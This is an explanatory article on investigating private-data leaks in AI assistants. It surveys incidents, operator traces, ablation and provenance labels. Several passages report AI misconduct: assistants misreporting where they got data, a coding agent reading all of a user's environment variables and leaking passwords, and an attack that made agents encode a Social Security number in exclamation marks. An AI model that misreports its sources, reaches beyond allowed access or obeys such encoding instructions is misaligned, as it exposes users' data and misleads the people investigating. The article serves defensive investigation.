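# Tracing a private data leak in a language model to its prompt, retrieved documents, tools or training data

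## Where can private data in an answer come from?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into chat assistants, search tools, and agents that read email or buy things for a user. Sometimes an answer from one of these products contains private data, such as a stranger's phone number, a bank balance or a diagnosis. The source of the data, meaning the place that supplied it, can be hard to find because the model is only one part of the product and several other parts can give it text. An investigator who names the wrong source will probably repair the wrong part, and may also blame the wrong company, since the developer that trained the model is often not the operator that runs the product.

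In June 2025, a man in the United Kingdom asked the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp for the phone number of the train company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him a property executive's private WhatsApp number, according to the news report *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*. The OECD, an international policy body, lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*. It classes the case as a malfunction that breached the executive's privacy, but that classification does not identify where the number came from. The number could have appeared on a web page in the training data, a live search could have found it, or the model could have generated digits that happened to match it.

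Futurism reported that Meta's chatbot kept giving strangers the phone number of Rob Price, a Business Insider reporter, but could not establish how or why. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because Google's and OpenAI's assistants had both listed his number for pharmacies and other businesses. The two companies trained their models separately, so coincidence is unlikely, and a public page available to both is a better explanation. The assistants could have got the number from that page in training or through a web search, and the wrong number alone doesn't show which.

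Asking the assistant where it got private data is unreliable. It was little help in the WhatsApp case, where the same news report suggested that Meta may have trained the assistant to tell white lies when users try to correct it. Any assistant's answer to "where did you get that?" is also generated text, and the assistant doesn't look up a record of sources to produce it. Sarkar (2024) calls such answers "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output they explain, and cites several studies in which models misrepresented the real reasons for their output.

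In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. Without any intervention, the models gave the expected answer and named the expected source in 92 to 100% of runs under nearly all conditions. The researchers then edited the cache, the intermediate numbers that a model keeps for text it has already processed. They replaced the question-and-answer part of the cache with that part from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. Every reply about the source switched to match the other run, although the model's own document and answer had not changed. Deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered changed no replies.

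So these replies depend on something real that the act of answering leaves behind. But the test covered easy facts and allowed only two replies, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such replies are reliable in general. A deployed assistant faces more possibilities, including another user's session, and the model cannot see the code that assembled its input. Conversation makes a model's reports about its sources less reliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell items they had generated from items that came from outside. Accuracy was close to perfect in single trials, but the pattern of errors changed when the test added a delay. When the researchers gave corrective feedback, much as a user does when disputing a phone number with a chatbot, the models' confidence stopped tracking their accuracy. A model's account of its own sources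 is therefore only a lead to check.

### How a product puts an answer together

Suppose an employee asks a workplace assistant for the mobile number of a colleague, Dana. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a working model of such products, which we can use to follow the question through the assistant.

Before the model runs, the product's code builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer. The context includes the conversation so far, any files the employee has attached, and the operator's instructions, which the employee usually can't see. Many products also add stored memories, which are notes from earlier conversations that the code copies from a database outside the model when they seem relevant. The code may also use retrieval, searching a document store or the web and adding the passages it finds.

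The model uses its weights, the numbers that training fixed, to turn this context into a probability for each possible next token. A separate rule picks one token, and the process repeats. Lin describes the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training data, and they contain no list of documents. They do not change while people use the product, so the employee's question does not by itself train the model. The model can still reproduce some training text because of memorization, which means that the weights encode a specific training sequence and the model generates it with unusually high probability.

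Instead of answering the employee, the model may output a tool call, which is a request that the product's code carries out, such as searching the mailbox for "Dana". The code adds the returned text, called the tool result, to the context and runs the model again. An agent can repeat this loop many times before it shows the user anything. An output filter may then scan the draft answer and block it. The filter adds no private data, but it can hide a leak, because a number it blocks is still in the source it came from.

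### Seven candidate sources

Dana's number could reach the employee's screen in seven ways, and the digits would look the same each time.

1. The user's prompt or conversation: that morning the employee pasted in an email with Dana's signature at the bottom.
2. A stored memory: in March the employee mentioned the number in another chat, and the product saved it.
3. A retrieved document: the search found an emergency contact list that the employee should never have been able to open.
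4. A tool result: the assistant searched the mailbox and a message from Dana came back.
5. The weights: the number stood on an old conference page in the training data.
6. A fault that mixes users' data: the product attached part of Dana's own session to the employee's.
7. No source at all: the model guessed a plausible number and hit a real one, or deduced it from harmless facts, such as a company rule that builds phone numbers from desk numbers.

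Users often fail to recognise their own data when it comes back from an old conversation or a saved memory. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that people cannot remember everything they have typed into a chatbot, and some feel that it has more information about them than they have themselves. An apparent leak may therefore be the product working as designed, perhaps in front of the wrong audience, as when a voice assistant reads a private detail aloud in public.

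Tools can also expose data that users didn't know the model could reach. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters story from November 2026, describes internal posts by Meta employees about Muse, the company's new personal agent. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had never knowingly connected to it. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. The agent read the messages through its permission to see notifications on an Android phone, and through accessibility settings and screenshots on an Apple laptop. The data therefore came from a tool result, not from training data or a failure of encryption. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

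The source of a second Muse message is much harder to identify. An employee who used the agent for fishing weather and tides received two bank balances, exact to the cent, and wrote that he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the figures were someone else's. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports that another employee's post about a different message raised a "possible cross-account context leak". A member of Meta's AI team blamed hallucination, meaning that the model had made things up. According to this person, built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions had triggered it, and the made-up content tended towards uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages were confirmed hallucinations but does not say who confirmed them, and Reuters could not establish whether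 the balances were real.

The exact cents don't show whether the balances are real, because a model can make up a precise figure as easily as a round one. Someone would have to check whether any customer held those balances, or look in the operator's trace, the stored record of everything that entered and left the model for that answer. If another customer's data had entered the context, the trace should contain it.

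Deduction differs from the other sources because the private fact need not be recorded anywhere. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in April 2025 people uploaded photos of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly. Models can also infer a writer's location or occupation from text. A model's guess may be false, but a guessed phone number still does harm if it belongs to a real person. To tell a guess from recall, an investigator needs matched controls, which are similar texts that the model cannot have trained on.

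### Memorization is one route among several

Research on privacy in AI has concentrated on a small part of this list. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 into five types of incident. Its labels matched a human's on 96% of a 50-paper sample. The five types correspond roughly to the seven sources as follows.

| Type of incident | Share of papers | Sources it covers |
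|---|---|---|
| Training data comes out of the model | 48.4% | Weights |
| Chats escape through the provider, by a breach or by consent that users did not understand | 43.6% | Faults that expose users' data, though often with no model involved |
| The model infers personal attributes | 5.8% | No source: deduction |
| Chats and context escape through retrieval, tools and agents | 2.0% | Conversation, stored memory, retrieved document, tool result |
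| The model gathers scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% | Retrieved web pages |

Four of the seven sources together account for 2% of the papers. The wild guess, which may explain the property executive's case, has no row in the table. These shares measure researchers' attention, and real leaks could be distributed quite differently. Anyone who starts from the research literature will tend to suspect the weights first, and the table is a good reason not to settle on them too quickly.

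Mireshghallah and Li go further and call the danger from word-for-word recall of pre-training data overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage, on huge collections of mostly public text.) They make an exception for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller and more specialised data set, and cite a rise in memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, also find fine-tuned models more exposed, because the data sets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. But they also cite studies in which models reproduced full names, addresses and phone numbers from pre-training. Because directories copy one another, a phone number can easily appear four or more times in the training data, so an investigator can't rule out the model's weights as the source just because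 the leaked data is a small private detail.

### When two sources hold the same record

Private data can also move from one source to another. The number the employee pasted into the conversation this morning will be in the operator's logs tonight, and if the logs are used for training, it may be in the next model's weights a few months later. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in autumn 2025 the major providers trained on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, while business customers generally had stronger protection. At OpenAI and Anthropic, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could allow training on the whole conversation even after the user had opted out. Developers commonly use such chats for fine-tuning, the stage where memorization is strongest.

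Chats can also reach the open web. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, became searchable after users pressed a share button. In October 2026, security researchers found over 6,800 share links from Meta's Muse AI in public DNS records, which link domain names to internet addresses, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026). Meta paused the feature. Once a crawler copies a shared page, a search engine can return it and a developer can train on it.

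A public web page can be both training data and a search result. Mireshghallah and Li report that Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in its December 2024 edition, and that 63% of them appeared on more than one page. Any of those pages that is still online can also turn up in a live search, so the same password may be in both the model's weights and its context.

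*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a retrieved document was also in the training data, a model can produce text that looks faithful to the document entirely from its weights, and nobody can tell the difference by reading the output. Yu and colleagues compared the model's internal states with and without the document, across nine model variants. This separated documents that were in the training data from those that were not with scores of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on how probable the model finds the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. The comparison requires access to the model's internals. It also detects only whether the document was in training, and Yu and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish which source a particular answer used. A trace showing that a page was in the context doesn't establish this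 either, because the model may have produced a number on that page from its weights instead of copying it.

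## What can the operator's records settle?

The operator's trace is the first thing to examine because it records the answer that leaked the data. Most other tests run the model again, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random may not produce the same answer. Many operators also delete traces on a schedule, so an investigator who begins with experiments on the model may later find the best evidence gone.

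### Searching the trace

Suppose the workplace assistant has given the employee Dana's mobile number as 07700 900123, and Dana complains. The operator can work through these steps.

1. Find the answer by account and time, stop any scheduled deletion, and recover everything that entered and left the model: instructions, conversation, stored memories, retrieved passages, tool calls and their results, the model's draft, and the text after filtering. An agent that ran the model nine times has nine contexts, and any of them may hold the number.
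2. Compare the model's output with what the employee saw. If the number was on the screen but not in the output, some other part of the product put it there.
3. Search the contexts for the exact string.
4. Normalise the text, which means reducing it to one format, and search again. For phone numbers, code can strip out everything except digits and compare the last ten, so that "+44 (0)7700 900-123" also matches. Names and addresses need similar treatment for capitals, accents, abbreviations and line breaks.
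5. Search by meaning. If the leak is a diagnosis, the word may never appear in the context, while a calendar entry for dialysis every Tuesday gives it away. A second model can look for such passages, but it will raise false alarms, so a person should confirm each one.
6. Find where the data first appeared, and which document, memory or tool call brought it in.
7. Check whether the employee was entitled to see that item at the time of the answer.

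Finding a string's first appearance takes care because contexts repeat earlier text. If the model invented a number on Monday and the employee asked about it again in the same conversation on Tuesday, Tuesday's context includes Monday's answer. A search of Tuesday's trace alone would find the number there, even though the model made it up. Stored memories can mislead in the same way, because some products save details from the model's answers as well as from the user's messages. The investigator has to trace the string back to text the model did not write.

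A match on a long string is also stronger evidence than a match on a short one. A UK mobile number has nine free digits after the initial 07, so if a context holds 2,000 unrelated mobile numbers, the chance that one of them equals Dana's is about two in a million. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so in a context with 2,000 random four-digit strings, the chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000, or about 18%. For short strings, the surrounding words therefore have to match too. A PIN, for example, should appear next to the right person's name.

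Passwords are well suited to exact search because a good one is long, random and unlikely to appear anywhere by accident. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the user's PC instead and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted the leak, but an investigator with the trace doesn't have to rely on that admission, because an exact search of the session's tool results should find the call that brought in each password.

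### Was the user allowed to see it?

Permissions are easy to look up but can be misleading. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows users only company data they already have permission to view. But according to John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, many employees can open files nobody meant them to see, because a site is open to all staff, a link is public, or nobody has checked a group's access for years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

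Before companies had assistants, most of this material stayed out of sight because it took effort to find. An assistant can find it in moments. The video in John's title, in which Copilot tells an employee that her job ends in February, is a sketch. But Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that monitors AI agents for businesses, told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Bargury has a product to sell, and the article gives no count. Still, a careless sharing setting is enough to cause such a leak. In these cases the employee did have permission, so the investigator must also ask the document's owner who was meant to read it.

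An assistant can also break a rule that applies on top of permissions, as Microsoft's Copilot Chat did in early 2026. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email or document "Confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the block working as intended after Microsoft's fix. The site's author sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

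The block failed for emails in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a code issue in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The emails belonged to the users who saw them, so the harm was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot presumably had access to entire threads in those folders, including emails that other people wrote. An investigator with the trace would find a confidential email in the context that the user was allowed to open but the policy should have kept out. The investigator would then place the fault in the code that enforces the label, not in the model.

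### What a hit proves and what a miss proves

Finding the leaked data in the logged input proves that it was available to the model when it produced the answer. The model may still have reproduced the data from memory, because the same document may have been in its training data. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the document from the input and running the model again.

Dates can sometimes rule out the training data without a rerun, because the weights cannot contain a document written after training ended. If Dana got a new phone number in October and the model's training finished in June, the weights cannot be the source. The model could have guessed the number, but the chance is negligible for a number that long. The operator must also confirm that nobody has fine-tuned the model on company data since June. Dates don't help with a number that Dana has had for ten years and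 has put on conference pages.

Failing to find the leaked data in a complete trace can prove more than finding it. If the data appears nowhere in the context, in any format or by implication, then the prompt, stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results are all ruled out as sources. The main remaining explanations are that the data came from the model's weights or that the model guessed it. The operator usually can't search the training data the same way because, as Du and colleagues note, the companies behind most leading models do not disclose where that data came from.

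The servers that run the model can also leak data by returning one customer's answer to another. The second customer's context will contain nothing suspicious, so to catch this error the operator has to search other users' traces from the same few minutes for the same output.

Sometimes the exact and normalised searches find nothing, but the search by meaning finds facts from which the leaked information can be deduced. For example, the context might contain Dana's desk number and the company's rule for building phone numbers from desk numbers. The trace then explains the leaked phone number even though no document contains it.

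### What traces leave out

All of this depends on the trace being complete, and many are not. A product may log only the user's message and the final reply, without the instructions and memories its code added. It may store links to the retrieved pages rather than their text, and the pages may have changed since. It may truncate long tool results to save space. If the operator rents the model from a developer whose service runs its own web searches, the operator may receive the answer and a few links but not the text the model was given.

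Privacy teams often have phone numbers and email addresses replaced with placeholders before logs are stored. A search of such a log for Dana's number will find nothing, even if the model received it.

The bill can be used as a rough check on whether the trace is complete. Developers usually charge by the token and report how many tokens each request contained. If the reconstructed context comes to 3,100 tokens and the developer charged for 4,600 input tokens, the trace is missing about 1,500. A search of the trace that doesn't turn up the leaked data means very little until someone finds those missing tokens.

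A complete trace covers only what passed through the model, and a chat product can leak data in other ways. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the web interfaces of 42 chatbot platforms, using a modified browser to link each outgoing piece of data to the user action that triggered it. On 21 platforms, outside tracking scripts received the titles of users' conversations, and on nine they received users' prompts word for word. Many platforms also sent trackers the user's email address, which ties the conversation to a person. If someone learns about a user's illness from an advertiser's records, the model's trace won't show how the advertiser got that information.

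### Three leaks that looked like the model's memory

The clearest example of a leak outside the model is ChatGPT's fault of March 2023, when some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the fault to a cache, a fast temporary store that lets the server avoid querying the main database for every piece of user information. Without that explanation, people could easily have supposed that the model had learned from those chats and was repeating them.

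The server and the cache communicated over a shared pool of connections. On each connection, requests waited in one queue and replies in another, and the server matched them by order. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection, possibly from a different user, then received that reply. The data was usually the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it was the expected type and the product treated it as valid.

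At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed billing data belonging to 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. This included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data was seen, because another subscriber would have had to open a particular email or account page during the window.

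Tracing the model would not have helped, because the billing details reached the screen without passing through it. OpenAI instead combined several data sources to work out whom to notify. It also improved its logging to detect any recurrence and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check is the entitlement test from the search procedure, built into the product so that it runs every time.

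The case for model memory looked much stronger with Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot also known as Iruda. According to Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, it began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used another app from its developer, Scatter Lab. That app gave dating advice based on users' conversations on KakaoTalk, a messaging service. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's privacy regulator found Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

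That alone would point to memorization. But the regulator also found that Scatter Lab had put 100 million real messages from women in their twenties into a response database. Luda replied by selecting one of these messages, so when it gave out an address, it was most likely repeating a stored message word for word. A match in the response database is close to proof of the source in such a system, because the system can't say anything that the database doesn't contain. A match is weaker evidence for an assistant that writes its own text, because its output doesn't have to come from a database.

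The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, in April 2021 for eight violations of the privacy law. It held that a mention of "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent for a chatbot. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the regulator also found that the company had failed to destroy the personal information of people who had left its apps, and had neither destroyed nor separated that of people inactive for over a year. An investigator therefore could not assume that a former user's messages were gone.

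Scatter Lab had also posted AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages with 22 first names and 34 locations. Anyone could have copied them, so some of the same data could have leaked without the chatbot.

Users later sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court ordered damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won per affected user (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). The court did not accept that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company has appealed.

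The third case began in August 2024, when a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their code, and exposing their contents. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), a research post by the Israeli AI security company Lasso, describes how its team checked the claim. The repository had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages. When the team repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the repository, it guessed at the contents from the repository's name, so at least in these tests it was not leaking private code.

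The team then found that Bing also listed one of Lasso's own private repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes indicated that the repository existed but returned no data from it, while Microsoft Copilot returned its contents. Bing kept cached copies of pages, and Copilot seemed to be using them.

To measure the scale, the researchers listed organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024, checked which ones GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for surviving copies. They recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and IBM. The copies contained more than 300 private keys and other secrets.

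Lasso (2025) says in its press release that it notified Microsoft in November 2024 and that Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January 2025. Microsoft rated the issue low severity and called the caching acceptable. After the change, people could no longer open the cached copies, but Copilot still could. On 14 January the researchers used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that had been taken off GitHub amid a legal dispute with Microsoft.

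Lasso had no access to Copilot's traces, so it had to infer its conclusion from outside. The inference is a good one because the researchers found the copies in the cache themselves, ChatGPT could not produce the same content, and Microsoft defended the caching without disputing that it happened. A trace would have settled the matter in minutes by showing the cached page in the context. It would also have shown that the permission check was flawed, since Bing was allowed to copy the page while it was public and nobody rechecked that permission after the owner made the page private.

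### When the answer never contains the secret

String search works only if the answer contains the private data as text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) shows that private data in the context can affect an answer that never mentions it, and that an observer can sometimes infer the data from such answers.

Their first experiment used eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They put a random number into each model's context with an instruction never to reveal it, then gave the model harmless tasks such as listing numbers of the same length. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses per secret and prompt. They used most of the responses to train decoders, mainly small language models that guess the secret from the text, and tested the decoders on the rest. All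 eight models refused every time they were asked directly for the secret.

The decoders still recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered the whole number for four-digit secrets 82% of the time with Claude Opus and 44% with Gemini Pro, where chance is one in 10,000. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct on Gemini Pro, against 10% by chance. These results come from the most revealing prompts. For secrets of four digits or more, the decoders did no better than chance on two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing from any model.

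The explanation that Fairoze and colleagues propose is suppression, meaning that the model avoids the number it has to protect. Suppose the secret is 47 and an observer collects many lists of two-digit numbers from the model. If the model picked numbers evenly, 47 would make up about 1% of them. If it turns up much less often, its absence gives it away. The researchers measure this as

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model produces the secret) / (rate expected by chance).

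A suppression score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance predicts, and 1 means it never appears. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it produced the secret at a little over a third of the chance rate. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leak and those that barely do, and the ordering within the leaky group is unclear. Firmer instructions to keep the secret could increase leakage. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's accuracy rose from chance under a terse instruction to 64% of digits under a long, emphatic one.

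A second experiment used stored memories, which makes it closer to an ordinary privacy complaint. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one user, such as health conditions or financial events, and had it do routine tasks. A decoder then guessed from each answer whether a given fact had been in the context. For comparison, a second language model read the same answers and looked for facts stated in them.

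| Test | Facts detected when present | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder, default setting | 63.8% | about 32% |
| Trained decoder, strict setting | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Language model looking for stated facts | 8.2% | 2.4% |

The false positive rate is how often a test says yes when the true answer is no. The decoder detected some facts that the answer never discussed, so those facts leave faint traces. If half the facts are present, a yes from the decoder at its default setting is right about two times in three. That is a privacy concern, but it is far too weak to prove what happened to one person, and the experiment covered a single user profile. The result for numbers also holds only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the instructions name the value to protect.

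Investigators therefore need to search the model's contexts as well as its answers. Suppose Dana believes that someone learned of a pregnancy from emails that an assistant wrote on Dana's behalf. A search of the emails finds no mention of it. A search of the contexts finds the stored memory of the pregnancy and every email the model wrote with that memory present, which is the full list of emails that could have revealed it. Rerunning the model without the memory can test whether it changed those emails.

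Fairoze and colleagues also tried a deliberate attack on personal assistants with a nine-digit US Social Security number in their files. The attacker's message told the agent to use a certain number of exclamation marks for each digit. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the first digit this way in 97.1% of trials, and the other eight in 76.5% of the trials where the first had leaked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 88.6% and 46.8%. In 69 of 70 trials, Claude also wrote the number in plain text before encoding it, which an exact search would catch. Gemini never wrote it in plain text, so the evidence would be the attacker's message, which is in the trace if the operator logs incoming messages in full.

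### Labels that travel with the data

An operator can label every document and tool result when the code first fetches it, and keep the label attached at each later step. This avoids some of the work of tracing text to its source after a leak. Security engineers have long used this idea in ordinary programs, under names such as taint tracking and information-flow control.

A typical label holds the item's identity, its origin and the list of people allowed to read it. When the model produces text, the code gives that text a label built from the labels of everything in the context. The safe rule is to allow only people who appear on every list. Suppose an agent reads a staff calendar that Dana, Ana, Ben and the employee may all see, and an emergency contact list that only Ana and Ben may see. Only Ana and Ben may then read any summary the model writes. If the agent saves the summary as a note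 and opens it again a week later, the note still has its label. Before the product shows the text to the employee, the code checks the label and blocks the text because the employee isn't on the list.

The check ignores wording, so paraphrase, exclamation marks and the faint traces of a stored memory don't defeat it. In an investigation, the labels also list every item that could have influenced an answer, even if the operator has deleted the text.

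The drawback is that labels cover everything in the context, whether or not the model used it, so one confidential file in a long task can cause every later output to be labelled confidential. An agent that works for hours may end up unable to show its user anything. Operators can limit this by giving each subtask its own context, so that the contact list never mixes with the calendar, but they may be tempted to loosen the rules instead.

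Labels also work only if the code enforces them. In the Copilot Chat fault, the product processed emails even though they were labelled confidential. A label is lost when data leaves the system that enforces it. If the employee takes a screenshot of a labelled document and uploads it the next day, the upload is a new image with no restrictions.

### The cost of keeping everything

A full trace copies the private data it helps to track down, along with everything else the model received. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had left an online storage folder open. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed any malicious access. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M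 Files*, reports that business documents were also exposed. Full traces would be more sensitive than chat logs because they also contain the retrieved documents and tool results.

Many business customers therefore pay for zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store their text. This can make a suspected leak harder to investigate. In 2026 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had asked what kind of bricks the user wanted for a Minecraft temple, which had nothing to do with the work. milesrichardson-edb, in *[Bug] Potential session/cache leakage between workspace instances or consumer accounts*, suspected a leak from another customer's session, but a hallucination would explain the question just as well. The workspace had zero data retention, so the provider may never have had the record that could best decide between the two.

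As a compromise, an operator can keep full traces for a few weeks under tight access, and preserve a particular trace for longer when someone complains. It can also store fingerprints in place of the data. For each phone number, email address or account number in a context, the system normalises the value, computes a scrambled code from it, and saves that code with the ID of the source document. When Dana complains, the operator computes the fingerprint of Dana's number and looks it up.

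The operator has to use a secret key to compute the fingerprints. There are only a billion possible UK mobile numbers, and without a key a thief with one graphics card could compute the fingerprints of all of them in seconds. The operator also can't search fingerprints by meaning, so a search for a diagnosis won't find the fingerprint of "dialysis". It can use fingerprints to learn which document held Dana's number, but it can't run the model again on the same context unless it has kept the text.

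## What does rerunning the model without the suspected text show?

Suppose the trace shows that the assistant retrieved an emergency contact list with Dana's number in it. The operator can delete the list and run the model again to learn whether the model copied the number from the list or produced it from its weights. This method, called ablation, is a counterfactual test because it compares what the model does with and without the list.

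### Measuring the difference

The rerun should use the same model version and stored context, with only the suspected text removed. A single rerun may differ from the original by chance, so the operator should also compare probabilities if the system reports them. The operator gives the model each version of the context, followed by the original answer up to the number, for example "Dana's mobile number is", and reads off the probability of each digit in the original number. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole number.

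Suppose each of the nine free digits in Dana's number is one token. With the list in the context, the model gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.988, so the whole number has a probability of 0.988^9, or about 0.9. Without the list, the model has no information about the number and gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so the whole number has a probability of (1/10)^9, or one in a billion. This drop shows that the context supplied the number, because the weights alone would almost never produce it.

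Now suppose the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 when the list is removed. If nothing else in the context holds the number, the model can produce it from its weights alone. We still can't tell what part the list played in the leak, because with the list present the model may have copied the number, recalled it or done some of both, and the probability would be about 0.95 in every case.

Results can also fall in between. If the probability of the leaked number drops from 0.9 to 0.001, the list made the leak far more likely, but 0.001 is still a million times the probability of guessing it by chance. The weights, or some other part of the context, must hold at least part of the leaked number.

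Supplying the start of the answer matters because the model may refuse to answer when the list is missing. In a plain rerun, that refusal would look like evidence that the weights don't hold the number. The operator should also test the first place where the number appears in the answer, because the model can copy later mentions from its own earlier text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with an answer that gives a man's birth year and then his age. The age depends on the context, but testing only the sentence that states it may find no source, because the model can work out the age from the birth year it has already written.

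Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a passage mentions John, then Charlie, then "He". Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. In a contact list, deleting one person's name could attach that person's number to whoever is listed above. Deleting whole documents is therefore safer than deleting single lines.

Deleting a page can make the number's probability drop sharply even if the page doesn't contain the number, because Dana's name and job title on the page may prompt the model to produce the number from its weights. So the operator needs both the rerun and the text search, which shows whether the deleted page contained the number.

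### Two copies of the same number

Suppose the assistant retrieved both the contact list and an old email with Dana's number in the signature. If the operator deletes only one, the model can still read the number from the other. Neither deletion alone changes the output much, so an investigator who stopped there would wrongly rule out both documents. The operator has to delete both at once to see their effect. The invented figures below show how the cases differ.

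| What holds the number | Full context | List deleted | Email deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list only | 0.90 | 1 in a billion | 0.90 | 1 in a billion |
| The list and the email | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 in a billion |
| The list and the weights | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The opposite problem arises when the model deduces the number from two documents, such as one with Dana's desk number and another with the company's rule for turning desk numbers into mobile numbers. Deleting either document stops the model from giving the number, so deletion shows that the model needs both. But an investigator who tested each document alone would find that neither is enough.

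*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) handles both patterns with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players, which here are the pieces of text. Suppose the pieces are added to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order. A piece's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the chance of the number, averaged over all the orders. With two copies of the number, whichever copy is added first raises the chance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. With the desk number and the rule, whichever piece is added last raises the chance from 0 to 1, so each again averages 1/2.

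| Score of each piece | Delete it from the full context | Show it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the number | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Desk number and company rule | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value flags the right pieces in both patterns, but it doesn't distinguish one pattern from the other. It also takes a lot of computation because ten pieces have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice researchers sample a few orders at random.

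### Finding the responsible text in a long context

When the leaked data stands in the context word for word, a text search finds the passages to delete. But if the leak is a diagnosis that the model deduced from scattered appointments, there may be hundreds of candidates. Several methods give every piece of a context a score for its effect on the answer. The simplest is leave-one-out, which deletes each piece in turn:

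score of a piece = log P(answer | full context) − log P(answer | context without the piece)

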